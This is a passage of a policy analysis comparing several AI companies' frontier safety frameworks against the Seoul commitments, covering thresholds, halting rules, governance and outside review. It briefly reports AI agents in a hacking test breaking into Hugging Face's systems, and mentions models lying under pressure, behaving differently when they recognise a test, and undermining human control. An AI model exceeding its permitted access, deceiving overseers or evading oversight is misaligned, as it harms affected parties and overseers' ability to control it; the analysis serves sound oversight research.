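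The more serious gap comes between the fourth and fifth steps. Nvidia publishes no score at which the committee must reject a model, so the committee could approve one with a residual risk of 5 or 49 without breaking any published rule. Simkin and colleagues write that a model's risk level is correlated with "the maximum permissible harm", and cite Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds, but never state how much harm is permissible. They also consider the exact score for a single risk less useful than comparisons between models, so they may not have intended a cut-off.

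Nvidia could create the kind of threshold that the footnote allows by adding one sentence, such as "we will not release a level 5 model with a residual score above 10". But this would be a poor threshold for severe risks, because the formula has no term for the number of people harmed, and a hazard with a very low probability can't score above 16 even if it is permanent, instantaneous and undetectable. A catastrophic biological attack with a very low probability would therefore score at most a third as high as the disinformation in Nvidia's example.

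### The other elements

The three frameworks do better outside paragraph II.

| Items | Cohere | Naver (2026) | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: risk assessment and test results | Matching: tests throughout development, some by outsiders | Matching in part: covers services, with little on training | Matching in part: starts at the design stage; no outside evaluators named |
| 3–4, 9: thresholds and monitoring | Launch rule only | Absent | Scores without a limit |
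| 5–8: input, treaties, reasons and examples | Gives reasons for having no thresholds | Absent | Lists severe hazards but no intolerable situations |
| 10: mitigations | Matching | Present: nothing on protecting model weights | Matching |
| 11: process at a threshold | Present: fixes regressions before launch | Present: measures depend on impact | Present: approval depends on risk level |
| 12: halting | Absent | Absent | Present: development only |
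| 13: checks on mitigations | Matching | Present | Matching |
| 14: internal governance | Matching | Matching | Matching |
| 15: public transparency | Present: evaluation results | Present: progress reports | Present: model cards |
| 16: role of outsiders | Matching in part | Matching in part | Present |

On halting development, METR quotes a single phrase from Nvidia's framework: "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Nvidia doesn't explain what would make a pause necessary, so no outsider could show that it had broken this promise. The framework also lists withdrawing or deleting a model as a last resort, but only among measures that "can be considered".

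METR finds no halting condition of either kind in Cohere's framework, which seems right, if slightly harsh. Fixing regressions before launch can delay a launch, but the trigger is a worse test result, not a severe risk that mitigations can't contain. With Naver's earlier rule gone, none of the three current texts contains the full halting commitment from paragraph IV.

Governance is their strongest area because all three specify who decides. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision on a launch to the Chief Scientist, while the modelling team runs the final evaluation. Naver separates these roles better. Its service teams carry out the framework, the AI Safety Center supports and manages their work, and the board makes the final decision. At NVIDIA, a level 5 model can drop to level 4 if engineers technically restrict it to a well-defined use, and approval then passes from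 an independent committee to a business unit leader. The restriction may well reduce the risk, but it also makes the review less independent.

Cohere gives the most detail about involving outsiders. It names the US standards agency NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as possible participants in its red-teaming, and thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework. Naver seeks advice from independent experts on evaluations and important decisions but doesn't name them. None of the three companies explains whether outsiders check that it follows its framework, which paragraph VIII also covers.

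### The case for a different design

Cohere announced its framework in February 2025, presenting it as part of its focus on real-world risks and the needs of business customers. Paragraph I of the Seoul text partly supports this approach. It calls for risk assessments that consider the context of deployment, so Cohere is entitled to treat malware as less likely from an office tool than from a public chatbot. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere makes a similar argument against thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, because the same compute can carry different risks in different settings. That argument has less force against capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do.

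A business setting also protects the public only while the model stays in it. Cohere lists model theft among its main risks, and no employer would be enforcing an acceptable-use policy on someone who stole a model. When customers run a model on their own servers, Cohere has no access to their data and relies on them to monitor for misuse. Under the Seoul commitments, Cohere can take such conditions into account when it sets a threshold, for instance by refusing to offer a model with certain abilities outside closely monitored deployments. But it can't leave out severe risks because its customers worry more about other ones.

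Naver argues that safety now depends on the whole service, including models from other developers. That could justify leaving some model-level thresholds to those developers, provided Naver identified whose frameworks it relied on. The argument wouldn't exempt Naver's services from the commitments, which cover frontier "models or systems", since a service built on another company's frontier model is arguably such a system.

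Nvidia has the best defence, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI and its framework states that the company had no frontier models under development. But Nvidia counts a model as frontier only if it exceeds the most advanced existing models, whereas the Seoul definition also includes models that match them. Nvidia promises to restrict access to a model's weights if the model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, but it doesn't specify which test results would count as showing them.

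## xAI and Magic: numerical thresholds and what happens when they are crossed

Unlike Nvidia, xAI and Magic both set thresholds as test scores. xAI, which develops the Grok models, published scores that a model should meet before release. Magic, which builds AI for programming, chose a score at which it must have tests for dangerous abilities ready. Numbers make thresholds easier to check, but a number alone doesn't satisfy paragraph IV, which calls for an explicit process to follow once a model reaches a threshold.

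### xAI's draft

On 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline, xAI (2025) published a draft *Risk Management Framework*. It covered only future models "not currently in development", so it did not apply to any version of Grok already in use or in development. Its thresholds were placeholders of the form "X% (e.g. 15%)".

| Benchmark | What it measures | Example cut-off | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
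| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory questions, some with images | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best model 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice knowledge related to biological weapons | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing altered laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding an error planted in a protocol | 20% | Experts 38.4% |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Best model 35% |
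| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |
| MASK | How often a model lies under pressure | 50% | None |

The draft had four more example cut-offs for what a model appears to value, including whether it prefers outcomes that give it power.

Most companies add safeguards once a model scores above a capability threshold. xAI instead set ceilings that Grok had to stay under with its safeguards in place. These were strict, since GPT-4, then almost two years old, already scored above both WMDP ceilings. But a model can score low by refusing to answer and still answer when someone words the question cleverly, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get past the refusals. xAI promised adversarial testing by internal and external red teams but set no pass mark for it.

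The draft also came close to stating what crossing a threshold would mean. Safeguards would be "adequate only if" Grok scored within the thresholds, and xAI intended to have adequate safeguards before general release. But the draft made an exception for releases whose expected benefits might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. Ten days later, a second draft from xAI (2025) still had placeholders and left the real thresholds to a future version.

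### Two numbers

xAI (2025) set two thresholds in the framework it finalised on 20 August 2025. For biological and chemical weapons, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. For loss of control, a model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares its answers to the same question when asked neutrally and when pressured to lie.

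xAI kept most of the draft's other benchmarks as measurements without limits. It planned to add more thresholds, and xAI (2025) repeated that plan word for word in the version of 30 December, which had the same two cut-offs and no new ones.

Both remaining thresholds measure what a model tends to do, whereas most of those in the draft measured what it can do. The footnote to paragraph II allows this. But as with Cohere's launch rule, a model could become much more capable, for instance at virology, without moving closer to either threshold.

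### After a breach

The Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that xAI's framework didn't link a breach to decisions about mitigation or deployment, and it repeated the finding in July 2026. METR, however, codes a condition for halting deployment as present. Four passages in the August text bear on the disagreement:

1. xAI calls each cut-off its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". Taken alone, this implies that it won't deploy a model that fails.
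2. In the section on deployment decisions, xAI says it will "balance various factors" and that the extent of some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. The draft's "adequate only if" sentence is gone.
3. The exception for benefits that outweigh the risks remains. The example is a model with a high risk of cyber misuse that xAI might release to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers.
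4. If xAI learns of an imminent threat, it "may" temporarily shut down the system involved. In the draft, it "would".

The institute is right about mitigation, because no passage requires xAI to strengthen a safeguard after a bad score. Its finding on deployment is slightly too strong, because the first passage ties the cut-offs to deployment. METR's coding is defensible for the same reason. The shutdown clause arguably supports it too, although that clause concerns an emergency in a running system, not a failed test. But xAI may set the deployment condition aside when it expects enough benefit, which makes it much weaker than the promise in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. The August framework therefore has a halting commitment for deployment, though not the one Seoul requires, and has none for development.

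In the December version, xAI added plans for internal tools that raise an alert when a model breaches a threshold, periodic audits by the staff responsible for each risk ("risk owners"), and pre-deployment reviews that include benchmark results. However, xAI didn't state what a risk owner must do on receiving an alert, or what a review must conclude when a model fails.

### The June 2026 rewrite

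The institute's second finding is based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it can't cover the version that took effect on 30 June. xAI (2026) largely reversed the problem in that version.

xAI's framework no longer contains the exception for benefits. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after considering the risk that remains with safeguards in place. This covers development as well as deployment and is close to paragraph IV, so the halting commitment could fairly be called a match.

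xAI also no longer names a benchmark or a cut-off. It refers to "risk tiers" for each category of risk but doesn't list them, and it doesn't say who makes the "overall judgment" of the evidence that the final decision reflects. xAI now commits to a firm consequence, which its earlier limits lacked, but it doesn't publish the limits that would trigger it.

The August text focused on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the December text took a similar definition from Californian law, but the June text has no such figure. The June text also omits two passages from earlier versions, one that named SecureBio, NIST and the think tank RAND among the groups that helped identify the critical steps towards a biological weapon, and one that listed results xAI might publish.

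In its June framework, xAI promises to weigh expert red-teaming and estimates of probability and severity, with a safety margin, which could track danger better than two test scores. The framework also follows the structure of the EU's code of practice. But xAI could have made these changes and still published the tiers. The framework also doesn't explain why xAI dropped the cut-offs, although the Seoul preamble requires an explanation.

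### Magic's 50% trigger

Magic wrote its *AGI Readiness Policy* in July 2024, before it joined the Seoul commitments. Its trigger is a score above 50% at the end of a training run on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming contest problems. The best public models scored slightly below 50% at the time. Magic also uses private benchmarks with private thresholds, which outsiders can't check.

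By the time a model crosses 50%, Magic must have detailed evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which the policy left for later. Crossing the threshold doesn't itself mean that Magic considers the model dangerous. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, and might also cover help with biological weapons. If they aren't ready when a model crosses the threshold, Magic promises to halt further model development until they are.

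This is a real and unusually concrete halting condition, but its trigger is a lack of tests, not excessive risk. The halt ends once the tests exist, whatever their results. If a model then fails them, Magic promises safety measures that include pausing development in the worst case. That second pause is closer to what paragraph IV requires, but it depends on red lines that Magic had not yet turned into tests.

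### A model just over the line

Suppose xAI's internal benchmark has 200 restricted queries (the company hasn't published the number) and a new Grok model answers 11 of them, or 5.5%. Suppose also a new Magic model scores 51% on LiveCodeBench.

| | xAI, December 2025 text | xAI, June 2026 text | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a published line? | Yes: the limit is below 5% | No published line | Yes: the trigger is 50% |
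| What must the company do? | Review the result; no specific fix | Proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Tell its leadership and board, then run the evaluations or halt development until they are ready |
| By when? | No deadline | Before proceeding | Immediately, for the report |
| Who decides? | Not stated | Not stated | Magic judges whether its tests are adequate |

Under the December text, xAI could add a filter and test again, restrict the model to trusted customers, or release it on the grounds that the benefits outweigh the risk. An outsider who somehow learned of the 5.5% could show that the model had failed to meet the criterion, but not that xAI had broken a promise by releasing it.

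A result this close to the threshold also depends partly on chance. If the 200 queries are a random sample of the restricted questions people might ask, the margin of error is about three percentage points. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 20, xAI would need the model to answer no more than four of the 200. The December text has no rule for handling this uncertainty, while the June text includes a safety margin of unstated size.

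Magic's process is clearer than xAI's, and the halt acts as a deadline because Magic cannot make progress on its next model until the evaluations are ready. The halt also gives Magic a reason to write the evaluations quickly and call them adequate.

### Do the scores track severe risk?

Paragraph II concerns severe risks, so a precise cut-off on the wrong test wouldn't satisfy it.

xAI's restricted queries come closest. They concern biology and chemistry that could contribute to a weapon, and a model that reliably refuses them is safer than one that doesn't. But an average can hide a concentrated failure. If the 200 queries were spread evenly over five topics, a model could answer 8 of the 40 on one topic and none of the others. It would pass at 4% while helping with a fifth of the questions about, say, acquiring a pathogen. Persistence matters as well. If a model answers each attempt with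 a 4% chance, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good filter may block all 20, but xAI's cut-off doesn't distinguish that filter from a leaky one.

MASK is a much weaker proxy. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. That is a little harsh, because people can't easily oversee a model that lies to them. Still, a model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass. xAI also acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that many loss-of-control scenarios assume hacking skills. It set no cut-off for those skills.

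xAI's lack of a limit for cyberattack risk has become harder to defend. In August and December 2025, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy because its models performed below a human professional in outside tests. By June 2026, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, but it still published no limit.

Magic's benchmark measures programming skill, which plausibly rises along with the ability to hack or automate AI research, but it is a poor guide to a model's abilities in biology. Its 50% threshold is low, which suits an early warning because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench for MAI-Thinking-1, a model it compares with others of similar size. The benchmark's problems change between versions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but any competitive coding model would now be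 far past 50%. For such a model, the threshold no longer works as an early warning, and the value of Magic's policy depends on the quality of the evaluations it promised to write.

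## Amazon, Microsoft and G42: accountability and outside input

xAI's framework never specifies who decides that a risk is acceptable. Amazon, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 say more about this. All three wrote their frameworks after the Seoul summit and cover most of what the commitments ask for, which makes them a good test of paragraph VI, on internal governance, and paragraph VIII, on outsiders.

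### Thresholds, mitigations and halting

Amazon sets one capability threshold each for cyberattacks, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what existing research and tools offer, to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon then promises to add safeguards, test them, and not deploy the model until they are adequate. The promise restricts only deployment, and mostly public deployment, so Amazon could keep training the model and use it in-house.

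Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Microsoft must lower a high or critical rating to medium or low through mitigations. If it can't, it will "pause development and deployment", which covers both parts of the halting commitment. Microsoft rates the model again after mitigation, so it also sets a limit on residual risk, which frameworks built on capability thresholds often lack. In 2026 it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities, but it is still researching how to set limits for them.

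G42 tracks biological threats and cyberattacks, and it has four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security safeguards. According to the passages METR quotes, G42 must restrict deployment if it can't reach the necessary deployment level, and must pause further development if it can't reach the necessary security level. Restricting deployment is weaker than halting it, and a model too dangerous to release could stay in development as long as G42 keeps it secure. Paragraph IV rules out both developing and deploying such a model.

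The three companies' biological thresholds look similar, but the companies would classify the same model differently. Suppose a trial shows that a model makes science graduates noticeably better at producing a known pathogen, although most of them still fail. Microsoft would rate this model high, because it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education. Amazon probably wouldn't say it crosses the threshold, because the graduates can't yet produce a weapon reliably. G42's threshold refers to people with only introductory biology experience, so the trial wouldn't show whether the model crosses it.

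Amazon and Microsoft also compare the help a model gives with what is already available, and Microsoft explicitly includes other developers' open-weight models. This baseline rises whenever a rival releases a more capable open model, so an unchanged model could be over the threshold in January and under it in June. Neither company has an explicit competitor clause, but this baseline has a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

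### Who decides and who checks

| | Amazon | Microsoft (2026) | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the risk findings | The senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates" | Frontier AI Governance Board |
| Who approves a release | "Senior leadership" | The same officers or delegates | Not among the board's listed duties |
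| Board or committee | None named | Board oversight through general corporate governance | A board of four executives, which escalates to the Executive Leadership Committee |
| Internal audit | No role stated | Through general corporate governance | Promised in the launch announcement |
| Reporting channels | General encouragement to escalate security concerns | Internal channels with an anonymous option and protection from retaliation | The Governance Board investigates reports of non-compliance |
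| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | Yearly by outsiders, more often internally |

Amazon specifies who is told when a model crosses a threshold but is vague about who then acts. The senior vice president for the model development team should be told, but probably has the most to lose from a delay. The Chief Security Officer could be a counterweight, though Amazon doesn't explain whether that officer can block a launch or who makes the final decision if senior leaders disagree.

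Microsoft staff who recommend releasing a model must argue that mitigations have reduced its risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The benefit test applies in addition to the risk limit, so a model within the limit can still fail the test, and large benefits don't exempt a model from the limit. Under xAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, large expected benefits could excuse a high risk.

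The weak point in this process is that Microsoft doesn't say how senior the decision-maker must be. It adds "or their delegates" to every mention of the Executive Officers and sets no minimum rank for a delegate, so either a corporate officer or a manager several levels down could approve a high-risk model. The officers or delegates must also judge whether the recommendation was a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities before they decide on the launch, which is a lot to ask of them.

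Microsoft also changed how it reviews the framework. In the 2025 text, which METR quotes, it promised to discuss improvements every six months and to publish updates "where appropriate". It now promises a discussion at least every twelve months and will publish all material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. The firm deadline is an improvement, but the longer interval weakens the framework. Microsoft attributes the new interval to regulatory obligations in one line of its change log. That explanation is thin, but it does give a reason publicly, as the Seoul preamble calls for companies to do. Neither Naver nor xAI explained why it removed its threshold.

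Of the three companies' oversight bodies, G42's Governance Board has the most clearly defined duties. It oversees the framework, reviews whether the company's most capable models comply with it, investigates possible breaches, and plans the response to them. G42's launch announcement named all four members, so outsiders know whom to ask: Andrew Jackson (Chief Responsible AI Officer), Adele O'Herlihy (Head of Responsible AI), Alexander Trafton (Head of Technology Risk), and Martin Edelman (General Counsel). But all four are G42 executives, which makes the board a management committee, not a board of directors. It also investigates breaches of a framework that it is responsible for implementing.

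Microsoft's framework and Amazon's governance section give neither a budget nor a number of staff, so readers can't judge whether the resources are "sufficient".

### What the companies do and what they plan

Amazon wrote its governance section almost entirely in the future tense, as a list of what implementing the framework "will require". Some of that has since happened. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) evaluated the company's most capable multimodal model under the framework. Amazon also describes using the framework to classify the risks of its Nova models in a report to the OECD. These documents are good evidence that Amazon tests its models as promised, but much weaker evidence about the review by senior leadership, which takes place in private.

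G42 was open about how much of its framework was still a plan. It set aside the first six months for governance structures, basic security and definitions of capabilities, and the next six for red-teaming and monitoring. It scheduled external collaboration for the last phase, starting in the twelfth month. G42 announced the framework in February 2025, so that phase should have begun in February 2026. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* has a section on the framework.

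Microsoft describes its use of outside evaluators and its reporting channels in the present tense, as things it already does. But it says only that it "will prioritize" contributions to better risk assessment methods and "expand" its collaboration with government and civil society, promises a company could keep with a very small increase in activity.

### One clause from each company

These differences matter most when an outsider tries to verify whether a company kept its commitments. Applying the three standards to one accountability clause from each framework shows how much an outsider could verify.

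Amazon promises that its evaluators will report any result above a threshold to the three recipients in the table. The clause is *present*, and it is *matching* because it assigns a responsibility to particular people, as paragraph VI asks. It isn't *checkable*, because the report is internal and has no deadline, so the public couldn't tell if the evaluators failed to make it. Amazon already promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. It could make the clause checkable by also publishing whether any result exceeded a threshold and when senior leadership approved the safeguards.

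Microsoft says its framework is subject to corporate governance procedures that include "independent internal audit and board oversight". This is *present* but only partly *matching*, because Microsoft doesn't say what the auditors or the board must do. Every company policy is in some sense subject to internal audit, so the statement would be true even if Microsoft's auditors never reviewed the framework. To make a firmer commitment, Microsoft would have to specify what the auditors examine (the test results, the security of the weights, or the release decisions), how often they do it, and who receives their findings.

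G42's clause provides for an "annual external review of the Framework" to ensure that it is adequate. The clause is *present* and *matching*, and it comes closest to being *checkable* because it has a date and involves someone outside the company. At least one review should have taken place by December 2026. But the clause doesn't name a reviewer or promise to publish the findings, so readers would have to rely on G42 to tell them whether the review had happened. G42 could fix this by adding one sentence that promises to publish the reviewer's name and conclusions.

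### Did outsiders help set the thresholds?

Under Paragraph II, companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors. All three companies describe some outside input, but not always on the thresholds.

Amazon thanks METR for feedback during the framework's development, but doesn't say whether METR commented on the thresholds or whether the feedback led to any changes. Amazon also says it is committed to working with governments, domain experts and other companies on updated thresholds, but it lists this among its efforts to develop further safety measures, so it is mainly an intention.

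Microsoft says that internal and external experts advised it on which capabilities to track, and that external experts informed its risk models, which describe how someone might misuse a model and where they would get stuck. This is closer to what paragraph II requires, because a good risk model helps show where to set a threshold. But Microsoft doesn't name the experts, so outsiders can't ask them what they recommended.

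G42 says it built its framework with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework*, reports that outside safety experts contributed to the risk analysis that identified which capabilities G42 should watch. This is the most specific of the three accounts. Choosing to watch for biological threats is easy, since nearly every framework does so. It is harder to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and G42 could have made that decision alone even if it consulted outsiders about which capabilities to watch.

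Naming advisers makes such claims easier to verify, because METR or SaferAI could object if a company exaggerated their role. The names also show that the pool of advisers is small. METR advised two of these companies and also publishes the survey that counts what their frameworks contain. SaferAI worked with G42 and later graded its framework in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. G42 scored 25% for documenting an executive risk officer, which doesn't suggest much leniency.

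Neither Amazon nor Microsoft reports that its government helped set a threshold. Paragraph II lets each company judge whether government input is appropriate, but it would have helped if both companies had briefly explained why they didn't think it was.

### Do outsiders assess the models, the framework or adherence to it?

Paragraph VIII covers outside involvement in three matters. The companies disclose much more about outside tests of their models than about outside checks on the companies themselves.

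| | Amazon | Microsoft (2026) | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of the models | Practice: outside firms and academics red-team models | Practice: qualified third parties run evaluations or review internal ones | No outside evaluators named in its public summary |
| Adequacy of the framework | Practice: METR's feedback on the draft | Outside experts advised on its contents, but no review stated | Intention: annual external review |
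| Adherence to the framework | Nothing stated | Internal audit only | Intention: external review, according to the launch announcement |

Microsoft gives the fullest account of outside testing. Sometimes it gives the third party access to the model, and sometimes the third party only reviews tests that Microsoft has run. Access is much more useful because it lets the third party try ways past the safeguards that Microsoft hasn't tried, rather than just point out that they are missing from the tests. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to bring outsiders in. This is sensible, since developers might prefer not to ask, but the company still chooses the outsiders and how closely they can look. It promises to disclose the extent of outside involvement "where applicable".

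It is uncertain what G42's external review covers, because the company has described it in two ways. In the framework, as METR quotes it, the review ensures the adequacy of the framework and compares G42's practices with industry standards. In the launch announcement, G42 says that annual external reviews will ensure compliance. A reviewer could judge adequacy, such as whether the thresholds are in the right place, mostly from the published text, but would need internal test results and records of decisions to check compliance. Paragraph VIII covers both, but the framework is more authoritative than the announcement, so it seems safer to credit G42 only with a review of adequacy.

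None of the three companies has a firm outside check on whether it follows its framework. Paragraph VIII doesn't require one, but it does require companies to explain what outside check they have, if any, and Amazon and Microsoft don't. Either could comply by stating that no outside party checks its adherence. Companies may be reluctant to say this publicly, which is perhaps why the requirement is useful. An outside check is feasible, since Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

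### Must a company publish its governance?

In a 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that frontier safety frameworks need to include risk governance, which determines who is responsible for a risk, who can challenge that person's judgement, and who verifies that the system works. A threshold has no effect until someone compares a test result with it, and the people best placed to do so often work alongside the team that wants to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports the same conclusion with experience from other high-risk industries, where independent oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

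At banks, the business unit that takes a risk commonly manages it, a separate risk department challenges the unit, and internal auditors examine both. At Amazon, it is clear who manages risk, the Chief Security Officer might challenge those decisions, and nobody visibly audits either job. Microsoft mentions auditors but not what they audit. G42 gives managing and challenging largely to the same four executives, although its launch announcement also promises internal governance audits. Even if a company with any of these arrangements published excellent thresholds, readers would still not know what happens when a vice president wants to launch and a risk officer objects.

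Companies could reply that they have governance their frameworks don't describe. This is plausible, particularly for large listed companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which have boards and auditors regardless of what they write about AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process that verifies, before release, that staff have addressed the risks. Amazon places its framework within a governance programme that provides a company-wide view of how well teams adhere to it. The Frontier Model Forum, in which both companies take part, allowed for this position in a brief that predates the Centre's report. But the Forum also calls for frameworks to specify internal and external oversight mechanisms, "as appropriate", so even the industry's own guidance doesn't treat governance as wholly private.

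The reply works as a defence against the charge that a company has no governance, because Paragraph VI asks companies to have roles and resources, and a company can have a working committee without describing it publicly. But the signatories also promised to demonstrate their conduct by publishing a framework, and a framework can't demonstrate governance that it leaves out. Secrecy is also harder to justify here than for other elements. Publishing the details of a safeguard may help someone defeat it, and test results may reveal commercial secrets. An attacker or competitor would seem to gain little from learning which committee approves a launch, how often the auditors visit, or whether the Chief Security Officer has a veto.

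A link to another public document would be enough. Microsoft's framework links to its transparency report, though only in a footnote about a different standard. Amazon's reference to its governance programme is less useful because the promised visibility is "Amazon-wide", which limits it to the company's own staff.

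## Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta: thresholds with conditional responses

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have each published capability thresholds, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, and a procedure for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. The published text covers most of what paragraphs II to IV require. But each company also lists circumstances in which it may do less, and paragraph IV contains no exception for any of them.

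### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google has published four versions of its framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists the 17 April 2026 version as the latest. The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the cyber level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help compared with a world without generative AI.

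Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, so that a model is less likely to cross the level unnoticed between rounds of testing. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. One of these applies to a model so stealthy and so aware of its situation that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Of the frameworks covered so far, Google's most clearly addresses the request for monitoring (item 4).

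Suppose a new Gemini model sets off the cyber alert. The process would run as follows:

1. Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan.
2. If the model has reached the level, staff add safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, and test them.
3. Staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
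4. The "appropriate governance function" accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and Google releases the model only if it accepts.

Google also recommends security levels for model weights, using a scale developed by RAND. The levels are 2+ for the misuse thresholds, 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

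The process is much weaker on development than on release. For misuse risks, Google requires the safeguards in step 2 only before external deployment, so it may keep training the model and use it in-house without them. For the AI research thresholds, it also requires them before high-risk internal uses, but not before further development. Security is the only limit on development, and Google may accept a lower level than recommended if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks (xAI removed a similar exception for benefits in June 2026). Google's text therefore matches paragraph IV by implication for public release, but only partly for development.

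Google also does not identify the governance function that makes the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, describes the new version as an improvement overall but says that its governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical capability could open a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available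 in 2021.

The fixed date is a good idea, because the threshold doesn't rise with rivals' releases as Amazon's and Microsoft's do.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong security during development and, for the two misuse areas, safeguards before external release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

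OpenAI's decision process is easier to follow than Google's. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, receives the test results, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper research. Staff then report each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, and how well those safeguards work. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

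Leaving its conditions aside, the text is *matching*, because these rules together cover both halves of the halting commitment. It is less *checkable*. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what that phrase means. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so don't commit the company to much. OpenAI does promise to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but it doesn't promise to publish the pass marks.

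### What "halt further development" meant for Astra

The phrase is ambiguous, and its meaning became clear only when OpenAI had to apply it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

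OpenAI slowed development but did not halt it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirms that some Astra training and evaluation continued because it met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework's threshold was therefore not the only reason for the slowdown, and perhaps not the main one.

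OpenAI could defend its reading. The halt lasts only "until we have specified" adequate safeguards, and a company can specify new controls in a day, then resume any work that complies with them. Magic's halt has a similar weakness, because it ends once the missing tests exist. Under paragraph IV, by contrast, the risk itself must be low enough, however quickly the company writes its rules.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release and reported that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August. It has since released the model. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to revise it again before any model became Critical, but its August post still described the revision as future work. Constantin (2026) also reported this in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after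 the Hugging Face breach*.

### Meta's outcomes

In its original framework, Meta (2025) started with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. It then worked out "threat scenarios" that could lead to them and asked how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario. Meta argued that thresholds based on outcomes would last longer than those based on capabilities, because the technology will change faster than the disasters people want to avoid.

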